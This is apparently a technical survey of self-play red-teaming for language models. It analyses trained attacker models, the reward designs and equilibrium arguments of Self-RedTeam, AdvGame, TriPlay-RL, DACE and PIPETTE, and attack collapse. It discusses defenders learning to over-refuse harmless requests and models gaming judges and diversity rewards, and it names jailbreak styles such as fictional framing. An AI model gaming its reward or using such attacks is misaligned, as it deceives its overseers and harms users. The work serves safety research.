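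The defenses may also have covered too few attacks. All nine rounds of adversarial training produced looping attacks, so the victim had no practice against other kinds. But the new attacker beat it with another loop, so the victim had not mastered even the kind it had practiced against. Tseng and colleagues still think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defenses. If the variations are as numerous as Wu describes, covering them one at a time may never be practical.

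### Would other training methods do better?

Training against a population should leave fewer gaps than self-play with a single network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran a small test of this in a two-player game, freezing agents trained with several methods, including a league and PSRO, and training a new opponent against each. The league and PSRO agents were harder to exploit than an agent that had trained alone, but every agent eventually lost more than half of its games to its new opponent. None of the methods came close to an equilibrium.

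Plain self-play can also do well when the game doesn't encourage cycling. *GARIP* (2026) compares it with methods that keep a policy close to a reference version of itself. In the Coin Game, a simple two-player game, some of these methods produced agents that were harder to exploit than those from plain self-play. But in one of the paper's board-game tests, plain self-play did best, and newly trained opponents won only 25% of games against it. Those opponents trained for 400 updates, while the agents they attacked had trained for at least 1,000, so they might have found more weaknesses with longer training.

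Neither result is much evidence about Go, where the dedicated attackers trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest PSRO and similar methods as possible defenses. The direct test would be to train a strong Go program that way and then attack it as they attacked KataGo, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

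## Winning strategies that do not make a model safer

The rules of Go determine who won, however odd the play. Red-teaming has no such rules, so developers have to write the reward themselves, and a model may earn it in ways they didn't intend. The simplest is for the defender to refuse every request. An attacker can also win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense, and either side can exploit the judge's mistakes.

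### Rewards for refusing and for answering

Self-RedTeam, the single-model method of Liu and colleagues, guards against blanket refusal by using harmless requests for half of its 26,000 seeds. The attacker rewrites half of the harmful seeds and half of the harmless ones, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. Each role's private reasoning is hidden from both its opponent and the judge.

Call the size of the reward for harmlessness *h* and the size of the reward for refusing or answering correctly *f*. Leaving aside a bonus for correct formatting, the defender earns:

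| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | *h* + *f* |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | *h* − *f* |
| Harmful | Harmful | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmless | Harmless, and not a refusal | *h* + *f* |
| Harmless | Refusal | *h* − *f* |
| Harmless | Harmful | −*h* + *f* |

On every harmless prompt, a defender that always refuses earns 2*f* less than one that answers. But the rewards in the table still allow other wins that don't make the model safer. A nonsensical reply to a harmless prompt earns full reward because it is neither harmful nor a refusal. Safe advice in reply to a harmful prompt earns less than a plain refusal, unless the judge counts the advice as a refusal.

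To protect the quality of ordinary replies, Liu and colleagues also train the model to imitate its own earlier answers to harmless requests. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 36.9% to 21.0% without this step and was 38.1% with it. The reward is probably not the only cause of the fall, because a version trained without private reasoning scored 37.7% even without the imitation step.

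### Why an equilibrium would be safe

Liu and colleagues' theorem uses a simpler reward than their training does. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a safe reply earns at least 0, and a refusal earns exactly 0 whatever the prompt. The attacker earns the same amount with the sign reversed. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof is short:

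1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium the attacker has no better move available, so the defender must already be earning −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would earn 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

The second step requires an attacker that can send any prompt, but Self-RedTeam's attacker starts from a seed, writes a single message, and is penalized for drifting from the original model's writing style. If the attacker can't produce a particular dangerous prompt, the defender may never learn to handle it.

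The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but a language model usually chooses its replies partly at random. With random replies, the proof shows only that the defender's *average* reward on each prompt is at least zero. A defender could meet this condition by giving a safe and helpful reply worth +1 half the time and an unsafe reply worth −1 the other half, so an equilibrium could include this behavior on prompts the attacker doesn't send.

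"Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so a harmful reply that the judge always passes doesn't violate the theorem. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues point out.

The table's rewards differ from the theorem's because, in the table, refusing a harmful prompt never earns zero. If anything, they support a stronger conclusion. The best reply earns *h* + *f* on every prompt, so a perfect defender could guarantee itself that amount. If the defender averaged less on any prompt, the attacker could gain by switching to it, which can't happen at equilibrium. The defender must therefore always give a top-scoring reply to every prompt, including harmless ones. This argument also requires an unrestricted attacker and an accurate judge, and it ignores the attacker's bonus for keeping the seed's purpose.

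In practice these conditions don't hold. During training, the defender's replies to its own attacker were harmless nearly 100% of the time, yet WildJailbreak's stored attacks succeeded 48.9% of the time against the finished 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The defender had learned to handle nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, but those prompts covered far less than the full range of possible attacks.

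### Refusing everything can be an equilibrium

The theorem promises safety but not usefulness. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that a defender that refuses everything can also be part of an equilibrium. Take the theorem's reward, with +1 for a helpful answer to a harmless request. The table gives the defender's payoff:

| | Defender refuses everything | Defender refuses only harmful requests |
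|---|---|---|
| **Attacker sends harmful requests** | 0 | 0 |
| **Attacker sends harmless requests** | 0 | +1 |

If the attacker sends only harmful requests, both defenders earn zero. Neither defender can earn more, and the attacker can't push either below zero. Both pairings are therefore equilibria with the same payoff, so the rewards don't favor the useful defender.

The result depends on the attacker using only prompts where no reply is better than a refusal. La Malfa and colleagues assume this by considering only attackers close to one that already behaves this way. Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds violate this condition because the defender gains by answering them.

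Self-RedTeam's rewards also make blanket refusal unstable. Against a defender that refuses everything, the attacker does best by sending harmless requests, and the defender then gains 2*f* for each one it answers. La Malfa and colleagues have found a gap in what the theorem guarantees, but their result doesn't predict that Self-RedTeam will end in blanket refusal. A more likely failure is that the defender refuses only the harmless prompts that look suspicious, since refusing them earns full reward if the judge labels them as harmful.

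### Safer, or quicker to refuse?

For three Qwen models, Self-RedTeam cut attack success on WildJailbreak by 38% to 50%, while the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests they answered fell by only one to three percentage points. Both fell further in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with attack success dropping from 67.5% to 21.4% and the share of harmless requests answered from 98.4% to 93.6%. Both fell most in a copy of that Llama model with its refusals removed, where attack success dropped from 99.1% to 24.0% and the share answered from 99.2% to 80.6%.

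In Liu and colleagues' ablation on the ordinary Llama model, the two measures move closely together. XSTest, in the last column, contains simpler harmless requests that use alarming words.

| Llama version | WildJailbreak attack success | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 98.5% |
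| Self-play with private reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with reasoning and imitation | 21.4% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Fixed attacks with reasoning and imitation | 25.9% | 94.1% | 95.6% |

The version with the lowest attack success rate refused nearly half of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. It seems to have learned to recognize the style of an attack rather than a harmful purpose. Testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed this, because the same version answered more XSTest requests than any other.

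A defender can pass one test of excessive refusal and fail another almost completely. LLM-LAT, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama to 13.8%. The resulting model answered 82.4% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests in one refusal test, but only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

Against training on fixed attacks, self-play's advantage on this Llama model was small: 4.5 points less attack success, for half a point fewer harmless requests answered. It was larger on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where attack success was 37.2% instead of 50.5% and the share answered was 96.9% instead of 98.8%. (Self-play also produced more varied attacks than training the attacker alone.)

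The defender may also have learned to score well with WildGuard, the model that judged it in training and in several of the tests, without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues trained another defender with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and WildGuard rated it slightly safer than the first on most tests. They also ran new attacks and scored them with other judges. PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after reading each reply, succeeded 18.5% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, down from 30.5%. Overfitting to WildGuard therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though different judges may share some errors.

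X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 80% of its goals against the same model, down from 88%. With only 50 goals, that difference could easily be chance. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends single messages, so its defender was not trained against attacks that build up gradually.

### One network playing both sides

Sharing one network between attacker and defender saves memory, but each update for one role may also change the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacker, so the model merely becomes consistent with itself. Their mathematical argument needs a correction before it supports this claim.

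Let *J*(θ) be the defender's average reward when both roles use the weights θ. La Malfa and colleagues define the attacker's objective as −*J*(θ). If training followed the full gradients of both objectives, the sum would be

∇*J* + ∇(−*J*) = 0

and the model would never change. They instead give the combined update as the average of

*r* · (∇log π(reply | prompt) − ∇log π(prompt))

where *r* is the defender's reward and π is the probability that the model gives to a text. This formula holds only if each role's gradient passes through its own text alone. The defender's reward then adjusts the probability of the reply, and the attacker's reward adjusts the probability of the prompt. Self-RedTeam does train this way, so the formula describes the method, but it isn't the gradient of the objectives as defined.

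The distinction matters for the claim that one role's progress can spill over into the other. Let *g*_D be the average of *r*·∇log π(reply | prompt), which is the defender's update, and let *g*_A be the average of −*r*·∇log π(prompt), which is the attacker's. A small defender update of size η changes the attacker's average reward by about

η · (*g*_A · *g*_D − |*g*_D|²)

The second term reflects the defender's improvement and would be present even if the attacker and defender were separate networks. Only the first term, *g*_A · *g*_D, comes from sharing a network. Training the defender makes the attacker better at writing attacks if this term is positive and worse if it is negative. The formula doesn't determine the sign, and the term could be close to zero because the two roles receive different instructions.

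La Malfa and colleagues also point out that when an attack fails, the update makes the model less likely to write it again. They take this as a sign that the model avoids prompts it can already handle. But any attacker should drop attacks that fail, whether or not it shares a network with the defender, so we need experiments to find out whether sharing does harm.

### Separate adapters

To fix this, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the original model and train two adapters, one for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Their largest has about 250 million weights, roughly 2% of the 14 billion in the model it modifies. The two roles still learn from each other's text, but updating one adapter doesn't change the other.

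The separate-adapter attackers were clearly stronger than the Self-RedTeam attackers. La Malfa and colleagues tested each attacker on 100 harmful goals against the original Qwen model of the same size, with GPT-5.4 as judge. At 3 billion parameters, the separate-adapter attacker succeeded on 35% of goals and the Self-RedTeam attacker on 18%. At 7 billion, the rates were 24% and 9%. These gaps are nearly three times their standard errors, so the choice of goals alone is unlikely to explain them. When each attacker faced the other method's defender, the separate-adapter attackers succeeded on 17% and 18% of goals, and the Self-RedTeam attackers on 6% at both sizes.

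This doesn't establish that shared weights were the cause, because the two methods differ in other ways. Self-RedTeam updates every weight in the model, while the adapter method updates only a small set of added weights. The adapter-based attackers also wrote much longer attacks, averaging 233 tokens against 59 at the smallest model size. And the smallest Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of a prompt, which is a failure to follow the format rather than a lack of adversarial pressure. Training a single adapter for both roles would allow a comparison with separate adapters in which only the sharing differs.

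Stronger attackers didn't consistently produce safer defenders. The table gives attack success on two collections of stored attacks:

| Qwen model | Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| | HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7 billion | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| | HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
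| 14 billion | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| | HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

The adapters did much better on the smallest model, but at 14 billion parameters Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven tests of harmful behavior. On plain harmful requests from WildGuard's test set, the largest adapter-based defender did slightly worse than the original model (2.2% against 1.7%). Both methods left the models about equally willing to answer harmless requests. Some adapters became unstable during training and produced only strings of exclamation marks.

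### Attackers that provoke nonsense

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to the zero-sum reward itself. In their method, AdvGame, developed at Meta, the defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones with safe, related information. If the attacker's reward were the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker could win on every seed by confusing the defender into writing nonsense, which is neither a good answer nor a good deflection. The defender would then get practice at staying coherent but little at recognizing harm.

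AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the wrong *kind* of reply. On a harmful seed the attacker wants a compliant answer, and on a harmless seed it wants a deflection:

| Seed | Defender's reply | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe deflection | Low | Low |
| Harmful | Harmful compliance | High | High |
| Harmful | Nonsense | High | Low |
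| Harmless | Helpful answer | Low | Low |
| Harmless | Deflection | High | High |
| Harmless | Nonsense | High | Low |

The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam. Its attacker gains nothing when a harmless prompt gets a nonsense reply, because the judge checks only for harm and refusal. A nonsense reply to a harmful prompt earns the attacker more than a refusal but less than a harmful reply.

AdvGame also uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender, so the problem is unavoidable when both roles share a network.

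The judge in AdvGame compares replies instead of scoring them, because language models are better at choosing between two replies than at giving consistent scores. One round works like this:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed, and the judge rejects any that abandon its meaning.
2. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version, and the judge picks the better one.
3. The judge compares the better replies to the two versions, and the version that drew the reply the attacker wanted wins. If only one version kept the seed's meaning, it wins automatically.
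4. Training makes the winning texts more likely and the losing texts less likely, relative to the original models.

The judge sees the original seed but not the attacker's rewrite when it compares replies, so the attacker can't use the rewrite to influence the verdict directly. This makes it essential to check that the rewrite keeps the seed's meaning. Otherwise, the attacker could replace a harmless request with a different one, and a good answer to the new request would look like a deflection.

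Comparing two replies also produces a winner where scores might tie. This keeps training going when both replies are bad, but if they are equally bad, the forced choice adds only noise.

Since AdvGame isn't zero-sum, the safety theorem no longer applies. Paulus and colleagues show that an idealized version still has a single equilibrium, because a penalty for departing from the original model gives each prompt one best mixture of replies:

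π*(reply | prompt) ∝ π_ref(reply | prompt) · e^(*R*/β)

Here π_ref is the original model, *R* is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Any reply the original model could give keeps a nonzero probability. With their setting of β = 0.1, training makes an unsafe reply that earns 1 less than a safe one about 22,000 times less likely relative to the safe one.

Paulus and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with two versions of AdvGame. One scores each reply and trains with GRPO, and the other uses comparisons between replies. The GCG attack in the table searches for strings of characters, often unreadable, that make a model comply.

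| Model | Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame with scores | AdvGame with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | WildJailbreak attack success | 69.6% | 41.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| | HarmBench attack success | 31.6% | 16.8% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| | PAIR attack success | 45.0% | 37.2% | 15.0% | 7.2% |
| | GCG attack success | 61.6% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 25.3% |
| | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
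| Llama, 8 billion | WildJailbreak attack success | 58.6% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 72.8% | 45.6% | 69.9% |

On Qwen, the version of AdvGame with comparisons was far safer than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks and answered slightly fewer harmless requests. It had no advantage against GCG, which is consistent with AdvGame's use of a penalty to keep its attacker close to ordinary text. On Llama, both versions had low attack success but answered far fewer harmless requests than the original model. The version with scores had the lowest attack success and refused more than half of the harmless requests.

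These results don't show that the zero-sum reward was Self-RedTeam's main problem, because AdvGame also uses separate models, a much larger judge and more computing power. Its main ablations test a fixed attacker, the kind of judge and the use of averaged weights to generate text, but none tests a zero-sum reward. Both versions of AdvGame swap the attacker's rewards, yet the version trained on scores was barely safer than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench. Much of the gain on that benchmark therefore probably came from training on comparisons.

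In another ablation, Paulus and colleagues replaced the judge that makes comparisons with one that gives scores and kept the rest of the method the same. Rewards looked better during training, but safety and general ability were worse in the final tests. The researchers suspect that the models learned to exploit the scores. The two reward curves came from different judges, so they aren't directly comparable, but the drop in test results is still a reason not to trust training rewards.

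Three research groups, using different test procedures, measured different benefits from Self-RedTeam. On WildJailbreak, it cut the success rate of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 43% in tests by Liu and colleagues, 41% in tests by Paulus and colleagues, and 19% in tests by La Malfa and colleagues.

### Training the judge as well

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains three models in turn: an attacker, a defender and a judge. The defender earns −1 for a reply the judge classifies as unsafe, 0 for one it classifies as a plain refusal and +1 for one it classifies as safe and offering useful guidance.

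This matches the theorem's reward, in which a refusal earns zero. But if every harmful prompt allows some safe and useful reply, refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium, because the defender can always gain by offering guidance. The reward therefore discourages blanket refusal even though all the seeds in TriPlay-RL are harmful. But it can't teach the defender to answer harmless requests fully, and politely steering a user away from a legitimate question might still earn +1.

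After ten rounds of training, attack success against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. Scores on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following barely changed. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the defender stayed useful, but none of those tests includes harmless requests that look suspicious, the kind on which the performance of Self-RedTeam's Llama models dropped most.

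A fixed judge may fail on new kinds of attack, so Tan and colleagues train theirs. They collect exchanges between the attacker and several defenders, and a panel of other models labels them by majority vote. The judge learns to reproduce these labels. Its training objective doesn't depend on which side wins, so it isn't rewarded for favoring the defender.

On 3,000 test examples, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for a 4-billion-parameter judge, from 54.9% to 64.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the largest. The two smaller judges still misclassified more than a third of the replies. The 98.2% may overstate the largest judge's accuracy, because the test kept only examples where two automatic labeling methods agreed, and this probably removed many of the hard cases.

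Training the judge can't correct errors the panel shares. If the panel mistakes a subtly harmful reply for useful guidance, the judge learns the same mistake and rewards the defender for it. The defender then gives more such replies, and the panel mislabels them again for the judge's next round of training. Tan and colleagues warn that their closed loop may amplify errors in this way and recommend outside validation where the stakes are high.

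A changing judge also makes rewards from different rounds hard to compare. If the defender's average reward rises, either the defender has improved or the judge has become more lenient. Developers could tell which by saving replies from every round and scoring them all with one judge that wasn't used in training.

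## Why trained attackers repeat one kind of attack

Attack collapse is the narrowing of a trained attacker onto one or a few kinds of attack. It can happen even when the judge is accurate, because an attacker rewarded only for winning gains nothing by keeping its second-best attack. The attacker can then be a poor training partner, since it may use the same attack every time.

### The second-best attack

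Suppose an attacker knows two attacks. Attack A succeeds 60% of the time, and attack B succeeds 55% of the time. If the attacker uses A with probability *q*, its average reward is

0.60*q* + 0.55(1 − *q*) = 0.55 + 0.05*q*

This is highest when *q* = 1. An even mix would earn 0.575, only slightly less than 0.60, but the formula doesn't reward variety, so training keeps shifting probability toward A. As B becomes rare, training also provides little evidence of how well B works. An attacker that makes 500 attempts per training step and uses B once in 10,000 attempts tries B only about once every 20 steps.

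The defender then practices only against A. Suppose it learns to cut A's success rate from 60% to 10%. The success rate measured in training is now 10%, but B may still work 55% of the time, and anyone outside the training run can use it.

A stays the best attack if the defender is fixed, but if the defender learns, B becomes better as soon as A's success rate falls below 55%. The attacker can then switch to B, but only if it still tries B often enough to learn that B now works better. If it drops A completely, the defender may forget how to block A, and the two sides start to cycle.

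### Wording, meaning and strategy

Two attacks can differ in their wording, their meaning or their strategy, and each kind of variety has its own measures.

Self-BLEU measures how many short sequences of words an attack shares with the others, so a lower score means more varied wording. To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A larger average distance between embeddings means more varied attacks. To compare strategies, a person or a model sorts the attacks by how they work, such as through role-play or a false claim of authority.

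An attacker may use most of its strategies only once, so counting them can overstate how varied its attacks are. A common measure is the effective number of strategies, e^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* is the entropy and *p* is each strategy's share of the attacks. Five equally common strategies have an effective number of 5. If one makes up 90% of attacks and the other four make up 2.5% each, the effective number is only 1.6.

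A set of attacks often has one of the three kinds of variety but lacks another. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate comparisons of whole texts. Two attacks can share almost no words and still rely on the same trick.

### Early rewards for novelty

Researchers noticed the problem as soon as they trained language models to attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. They found that the attackers that succeeded most often also asked the least varied questions.

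*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) adds a curiosity reward for attacks that differ from the attacker's earlier ones in wording or embedding. A repeated attack therefore earns less reward, even if it still works. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-Generated Rewards and Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao et al., 2024) separates the choice of goal from the choice of attack. A language model first lists many goals, and the attacker then earns reward for achieving the goal it receives and for differing from its previous attempts.

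These attackers trained against fixed targets, and their novelty rewards compared texts or embeddings rather than named strategies.

### Does a learning defender keep the attacker varied?

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's attacker, which trains against a defender that is also learning, with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker with the fixed defender put 86.3% of its attacks into a single tactic, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of strategies was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play. The attacker with the fixed defender also drifted toward a few subjects whatever seed it received, and often lost the seed's purpose.

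This fits the example of A and B, since once the defender learns to block the most frequent attack, the attacker does better by finding another. But a learning defender was not enough by itself. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of any setup, including training the attacker alone.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attackers collapsed onto a few ways of framing a request, and they list this as a limitation of their co-training method, AdvGRPO. They tried two remedies that act on token entropy, the randomness in the choice of each small piece of text. The first pays a bonus for randomness in the opening five pieces, where they expected the attacker to choose its strategy. The second, called OPEFO, rescales the training updates to keep the entropy steady. They trained each attacker for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1:

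| Attacker | Token entropy | Attack success | Self-BLEU | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the wording more varied but lowered attack success by about ten points. A larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples and found that every version still hid the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

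An entropy bonus on the text does little to diversify an attacker's strategy, because the attacker can earn nearly the whole bonus by rewording one attack. If it can phrase attack A in 1,000 equally good ways, choosing among them at random gives an entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Choosing evenly between A and a different attack, B, adds at most ln 2, or about 0.7.

The two studies disagree only about co-training, for which Bullwinkel and colleagues report no measure of variety. Their AdvGRPO measurements come from attackers facing a fixed defender, and Liu and colleagues also saw collapse in that setting.

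If AdvGRPO's attackers do collapse more in co-training, its warm start is a plausible reason, because the attacker may have dropped most of its other strategies before the defender starts to learn. AdvGRPO also rewards the attacker for following one assigned strategy and uses a smaller set of goals than Self-RedTeam. Both could also contribute, but no experiment has isolated the effect of each of these three factors.

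### DACE: a reward for unused strategies

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs a reward defined over strategies rather than text. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a reward into co-training. It starts from MAGIC, in which Wen and colleagues warm-start a separate attacker by imitation. DACE adds a grid that crosses 12 risk categories, such as privacy and elections, with 10 attack styles, such as role-play and technical terms. The attacker names one of the 120 cells before it writes each attack.

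Yu and colleagues define strategy collapse as *H*/ln 120 falling below a chosen threshold, where *H* is the entropy of an attacker's attacks over the cells of the grid. An attacker that spreads its attacks evenly over 12 cells scores 0.52.

Their measure of forgetting takes the attacks that worked at an earlier step *t*₀ and averages the change in their success rate:

*F*(*t*₀, *t*) = average of (success rate at step *t* − success rate at step *t*₀)

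The defender has forgotten if *F* exceeds a small tolerance. This definition misses some forgetting, because it measures change from a step when the attacks were already working. For example, if an attack succeeds 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 150 and 50% at step 300, the defender has lost most of what it learned between steps 100 and 150, but *F*(100, 300) is −0.3, which counts as an improvement.

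**The diversity reward.** The program keeps an archive of successful attacks and calculates how much each new attack would raise the archive's entropy. It divides this by the largest increase that any cell could offer and sets negative results to zero. For a grid of only four cells, with 100 attacks in the archive, the rewards would be:

| Attacks already in the cell | Diversity reward for one more |
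|---|---|
| 60 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1 |

Without the division, the reward would shrink toward zero as the archive grew. A successful attack earns the full amount and a failed one earns half. Rewarding failed attacks also helps with disengagement, because attempts that all fail can still receive different rewards. In a test with GPT-4o as judge, the final DACE attacker succeeded against its own defender 5.3% of the time. At that rate, about 80% of groups of four attempts would contain no success.

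The defender trains on 64 new attacks and 32 archived ones from the replay pool at a time. For each archived attack, the program counts the replays in which at least one of the defender's four responses was unsafe (*s*) and those in which all four were safe (*f*). It estimates the attack's threat as (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*). A new attack starts with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, which gives 2/3. Before each round, the program multiplies both counts by 0.9, so old evidence loses weight.

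The program draws a random number for each attack from a distribution around that attack's estimate, then replays the 32 attacks with the highest numbers. The distribution is wider for attacks with few trials, so the program sometimes retests them even if their estimates are low.

DACE deletes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and *s* + *f* is above 2. For a new attack, this takes two safe replays, or eight safe replies in total. Safety Self-Play can delete an attack after one good reply. If the replies are independent, an attack that works half the time survives its first two replays in DACE more than 99% of the time, but one that works 10% of the time is deleted after them about 43% of the time.

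### What the DACE ablations support

Yu and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time and trained each version once, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender. The second column gives the effective number of cells in their archive, calculated from its entropy. The third shows the results of replaying attacks from around step 100 against the final defender of the same run.

| Version | Effective cells at step 300 | Success of step-100 attacks | WildJailbreak attack success |
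|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75 | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| No diversity reward | 12 | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| No replay pool | 70 | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| No warm start | 65 | 9.7% | 30.1% |

Each part mainly improves the measure it targets. The diversity reward broadens the archive, and the pool keeps old attacks from working. On WildJailbreak, results from three runs of the full method ranged from 6.2% to 7.6%, so gaps of eight points or more are unlikely to be chance. The grid had almost no effect without the diversity reward. Adding only the grid to MAGIC changed attack success from 19.8% to 19.3%.

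The last row shows that variety alone is not enough. Without a warm start, the archive was nearly as varied as in the full method, but the defender was much weaker. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker and more erratic attacker.

The effective number also overstates the variety of the attacks, because the risk category probably depends mostly on the seed request. An attacker that used a single style equally often in all 12 categories would score 12, the same as the version without the diversity reward. The archive is also more varied than the attacker's current output. Over the last 15 training steps, the DACE attacker used 88% of the cells and MAGIC's attacker used 46%, but their effective numbers were close, at 32 and 29, because DACE's attacker still used some cells much more often than others.

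A bigger concern is that the WildJailbreak figures in the table come from Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training rewards. When GPT-4o judged the same test, the full DACE defender failed on 25.7% of attacks and MAGIC's on 26.2%, so DACE's large advantage nearly disappeared. With WildGuard as judge, the rates were 25.7% and 46.7%. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the ablated versions would remain with a different judge.

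Results from attacks that search for weaknesses are better evidence of a benefit, because GPT-4o judged them. PAIR succeeded on 17.8% of goals against the DACE defender and 25.3% against MAGIC's. AutoDAN-Turbo, which develops its own strategies, succeeded on 42.8% against DACE's defender and 54.7% against MAGIC's.

The attackers differed more than the defenders. Against four models that neither had trained with, DACE's final attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time on average and MAGIC's succeeded 14.3% of the time, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. Collapse could explain MAGIC's decline, but so could disengagement, because its attacker rarely beat its own defender by the end of training.

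### PIPETTE: learning the categories from the attacks

DACE needs a grid that someone designed in advance, while PIPETTE builds its categories from the attacks. PIPETTE trains a prompt-injection attacker against a frozen defender and then trains the defender on the collected attacks, so the two are not co-trained.

He et al. first tested two earlier attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of its training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.4%. But the defender trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks was weaker. Against the worst of three unfamiliar attacks, it failed on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the defender trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of four such comparisons. However, there were only 40 test tasks, and the other three gaps were one or two tasks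 each. The results therefore show that training on more successful attacks doesn't reliably produce a stronger defender, but they are too limited to show that it produces a weaker one.

PIPETTE's attacker earns a coverage reward:

*r* = (1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − *E*)

*E* measures how well the strategies found so far explain the new attack. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, and the program looks for a small set of recurring strategies that can be combined to reproduce these descriptions. A second language model grades how completely the closest strategies explain the new attack, and the program rescales the grade to between 0 and 1. The program rebuilds the set at regular intervals but keeps the old strategies, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to one.

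Defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest worst-case failure rates in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20%. The coverage reward may not fully explain this result, because PIPETTE also collected more attacks than the other methods and combined its rewards differently. The main ablation by He and colleagues changes only the defender's training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage reward.

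### Gaming a diversity reward

An attacker can satisfy a diversity reward without finding a new strategy. When RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding varied wording and embeddings, according to He and colleagues, the attacker changed letter case, rephrased sentences and added irrelevant text but kept using the same strategy.

Rewards based on strategies are harder to satisfy this way, but an attacker can still exploit them in other ways. DACE's attacker labels its own attacks, so it could name a rare cell and then write its usual attack. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the attacker's on both category and style 94% to 96% of the time, with no steady decline, and the mislabeled attacks earned no more diversity reward than the others. They kept the classifier out of the reward because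 an attacker trained against it would learn to exploit its mistakes.

Even accurate labels can describe superficial changes. DACE's ten styles include slang and misspellings, so an attacker could fill several cells by rewriting one story. An attacker could also exploit the half reward for failed attacks. Failed attacks don't enter the archive, so a cell in which every attack fails stays empty and keeps earning that reward. In the published run, every cell eventually held a successful attack, which suggests that the attacker didn't settle for failed attacks. PIPETTE avoids this problem by rewarding only successful attacks, but its coverage reward therefore doesn't help an attacker that never succeeds.

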